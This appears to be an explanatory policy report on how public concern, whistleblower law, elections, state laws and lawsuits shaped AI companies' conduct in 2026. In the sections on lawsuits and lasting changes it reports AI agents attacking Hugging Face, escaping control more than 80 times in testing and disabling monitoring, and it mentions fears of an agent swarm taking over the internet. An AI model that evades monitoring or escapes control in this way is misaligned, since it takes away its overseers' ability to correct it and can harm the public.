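On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had all been pressing for more cooperation on safety between companies. In August Balesni had proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check what they are planning. Balesni says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the idea with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

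On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of both sides.

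| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information; raising safety concerns was not the reason | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but its use was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in the industry |
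| Contact with outsiders | OpenAI works with outside safety groups and will continue to | Talking to METR was Korbak's job |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | She had asked to lose it nearly a year before, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

The three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason for the firing only verbally and without details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI has spoken of a "pattern of misconduct" but has not publicly said what the researchers did.

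Outsiders can't settle this. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs, and an employee may sincerely misjudge what counts as secret. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators in November are also evidence against the researchers' fear that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to end outside oversight.

Whoever is right, employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired are safest avoiding all such conversations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that they feared this was happening. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid. His evidence is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but it is what one would expect.

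The case also had a precedent in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #8* that, by Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI had also asked him about his team's loyalty to the company.

### What the law protects

American law gives AI employees little protection if they warn about a danger that isn't illegal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and most state laws, though not New York's, protect only people who report a legal violation. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government, a case that Sayidali and colleagues consider.

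California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who warn of a catastrophic danger, meaning one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. They are protected if they go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but not if they go to METR or a journalist.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would set a lower threshold for protection, a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to move it quickly through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had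 also offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was stalled in the Senate.

### Colleagues at rival companies

Researchers at competing companies often know one another. For example, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on preserving models' visible reasoning, and their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People who have worked together can judge whether a rival's safety team is serious, which could raise trust in an assurance game. Familiarity can also lower trust, as it did for Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

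Employees could also help enforce an agreement on pace. Suppose a company secretly breaks one, and 100 of its staff know. If each independently has a 2 percent chance of telling an auditor, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to half a percent, the chance that anyone tells falls to 39 percent. In the earlier example of promises and inspectors, a deal among five companies required roughly 87 percent, and 39 percent is enough only for a deal between two.

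Real employees don't decide independently whether to speak up, and if everyone is waiting for somebody else to do it, the chance that anyone will is lower. Clear permission to talk to a named auditor would help. Anthropic's staff have more permission to talk to METR than OpenAI's staff have to talk to their evaluators, so on this point a rival has more reason to believe a promise from Anthropic than one from OpenAI.

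## How public concern changes what the companies do

Employees and the public can't order an AI company to be careful, so their concern has an effect only if it reaches someone who can penalize the company for rushing, such as a legislature, a court, a customer or an investor. Customers and investors have done little of this so far. For example, OpenAI gained business customers soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Laws and lawsuits are therefore the main ways left for public concern to change what the companies do.

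The effect of a penalty for rushing depends on whether it applies to one company or all of them. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a law imposes an expected penalty of 1.5 points on any company that rushes. Rushing now scores 2.5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and −0.5 instead of 1 against one that rushes. Being careful still scores 3 against a careful rival and 0 against one that rushes, so it is the better choice in either case, and both companies score 3. If a court imposes the penalty on only one company, that company becomes careful and scores 0, while its rival keeps rushing and scores 4.

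### From worry to votes

In June 2026, most voters thought AI was moving too fast, but only 6 percent named it as one of their two most important issues. People who worried about AI voted based on other issues.

Public concern had more influence in the November midterms. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But the question combined the two issues, so the result doesn't separate voters angry about their electricity bills from those who fear losing control of AI. Voters could also call an issue "major" without ranking it near the top of their list.

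Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their winners had campaigned against the AI industry. The party gained in so many places that it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. In the September AP-NORC poll, before the election, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The votes on data centres

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, had started more than half of the measures. The concerns campaigners heard most were about utility bills, water and pollution.

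These votes are binding, unlike polls, but they affect AI development less than the margins suggest. Many of the measures apply only to sites above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or expire after a fixed period such as 180 days. State law often protects already approved projects. More than 300 earlier local bans had delayed just three projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt cap.

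If local limits spread, they could slow all the American companies at once by making computing power scarce. But that would give no company a reason to test its models longer, and a company short of computing power could cut its safety research as easily as its capabilities research. Approved sites would also become more valuable, which would help the companies that already have them.

### What the AI industry spent

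The AI industry funded both sides of the argument about regulation, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for the two largest AI networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
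| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, but his supporters outspent it by almost two to one, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Leading the Future also spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost a seat her party normally wins easily. Musk, who spent far more than both networks together, put about $224 million into Texas, where Republicans lost nearly every statewide race (Miller,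 Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

Public opinion seems to have changed how the industry spent its money. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thought the networks pulled back once they saw how voters felt. Brockman also withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million in September. But a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may still hesitate to sponsor a similar law, even if the industry spends nothing more.

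### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws in response to concern about frontier AI. California's SB 53, already in force, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version that also required an annual independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill was not specific enough, and the final version follows California's law more closely and drops the audit requirement.

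Illinois restored the audit requirement. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI began the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. All three laws therefore came from concern that had grown more slowly, rather than from the shocks of that summer.

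Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Frontier companies offer the same models nationwide, so the laws work almost like a national standard and reach every large American developer at once.

The penalties are small, though. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws make it easier for outsiders to see what a company is doing, but they set no limit on how fast it may develop AI and hardly change what it gains by rushing.

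### Where concern stops in Congress

State laws have survived repeated attempts to override them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, and Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

The main House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan developed together. It would require incident reports and independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A power to stop development would change the incentive to rush far more than a $1 million fine would.

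Such bills usually stall before a vote by the full House or Senate. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven related bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that their talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" less than three weeks earlier.

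One of the hardest questions is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. If a weaker federal law replaced them, public concern would have led to less protection than before. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, this contradicts the company's earlier position that states should keep their authority "absent a strong federal law". That is true only if the draft is weak, and one policy expert called it reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since been rewriting that act so that it would override only less strict state laws, and Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

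The new Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, make a vote more likely. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. In early December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on the main ideas, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

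### Suing one company or all of them

Courts can act without waiting for Congress. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and became a public nuisance by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. California had a strong financial reason not to sue, because the industry's investment has helped move the state's budget from deficit to surplus.

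Bonta seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents he mentions as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The larger threats are a court order to change how OpenAI works and the loss of any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly SpaceXAI). They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Such an order would solve the collective action problem among the five, since none could gain by rushing while the others waited. But a judge would have to decide what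 "more capable" means, which the companies can't agree on, and halt a whole industry largely because of harm that hasn't happened yet. Developers outside the suit could also continue.

Pressure from officials can work without a ruling. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to obstruct OpenAI's planned restructuring, warned the company about ChatGPT's safety after several deaths, including that of a 16-year-old whose parents had sued. OpenAI announced parental controls the same week, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). It did so two days before the officials' letter, so the parents' lawsuit and the publicity may have mattered as much. The controls also cost OpenAI far less than delaying a frontier model would.

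### How concern can make cooperation harder

Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). His complaint also cites OpenAI's public report that agents had disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The nonprofits quote executives' warnings about catastrophe and Anthropic's admission to investors that insurers might be unable to cover one.

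Such lawsuits can make it cheaper to hide an incident than to report it. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in court, and there is a 20 percent chance that it would be discovered if hidden. If the company would also pay a penalty *F* when caught, hiding costs 0.2 × ($10 million + *F*) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if *F* is above $40 million. With a penalty of $1 million, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above about 91 percent.

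Aviation offers a partial solution. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA confidentially, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report near misses, while leaving them liable for attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

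OpenAI has not visibly become more secretive since Bonta sued. It signed agreements with four outside evaluators on the day he sued and published its perplexity figures two weeks later. It had probably planned both before the suit, so they are weak evidence of what its lawyers will advise next year.

Blame can also set companies against one another. When one company is in trouble, its rivals can win its customers by keeping quiet or by presenting themselves as the safe choice. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its work while Meta sped up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Campaign money has also divided companies. Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides in the Bores race a few months before the two companies were discussing common safety standards.

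False alarms are a slower danger. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas where false warnings were common. But a good warning often looks false afterwards. Suppose disaster follows 30 percent of a good forecaster's warnings and 1 percent of an alarmist's. A listener who first thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either should, after three warnings and no disaster, see only a 26 percent chance that the forecaster is good, even though a good forecaster would have such a run about a third of the time.

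If no swarm of agents has taken over much of the internet by September 2027, Amodei's opponents will probably call his warning a false alarm, even if better safeguards prevented a takeover. Such warnings would be easier to judge fairly if they included a probability and the signs that would raise or lower it.

### Which changes have lasted?

In August, OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing one kind of training for two weeks, putting its largest planned run on hold and expanding its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring is better evidence of lasting change than the pauses, because OpenAI has to keep paying for it. The company still released Astra on 3 September.

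It is less clear that public pressure caused any of this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the measures, the attack itself and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI announced them before Florida asked a court in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, so that request can't have prompted them. Fear of lawsuits and new laws may still have contributed.

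| Change | What preceded it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls in ChatGPT | A family's lawsuit and pressure from two states | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring | The Hugging Face attack and tests of Astra | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Public warnings by researchers and executives | Any signatory, for itself |
| State AI safety laws | Several years of growing concern | State legislatures, Congress or the courts |
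| Local limits on data centres | Anger about bills, water and pollution | Local voters, or state governments in some cases |

The last two are the most durable results of public concern so far, because companies can't undo them on their own. Neither requires a frontier company to wait before training a more capable model, though OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to wait for a while in 2026.
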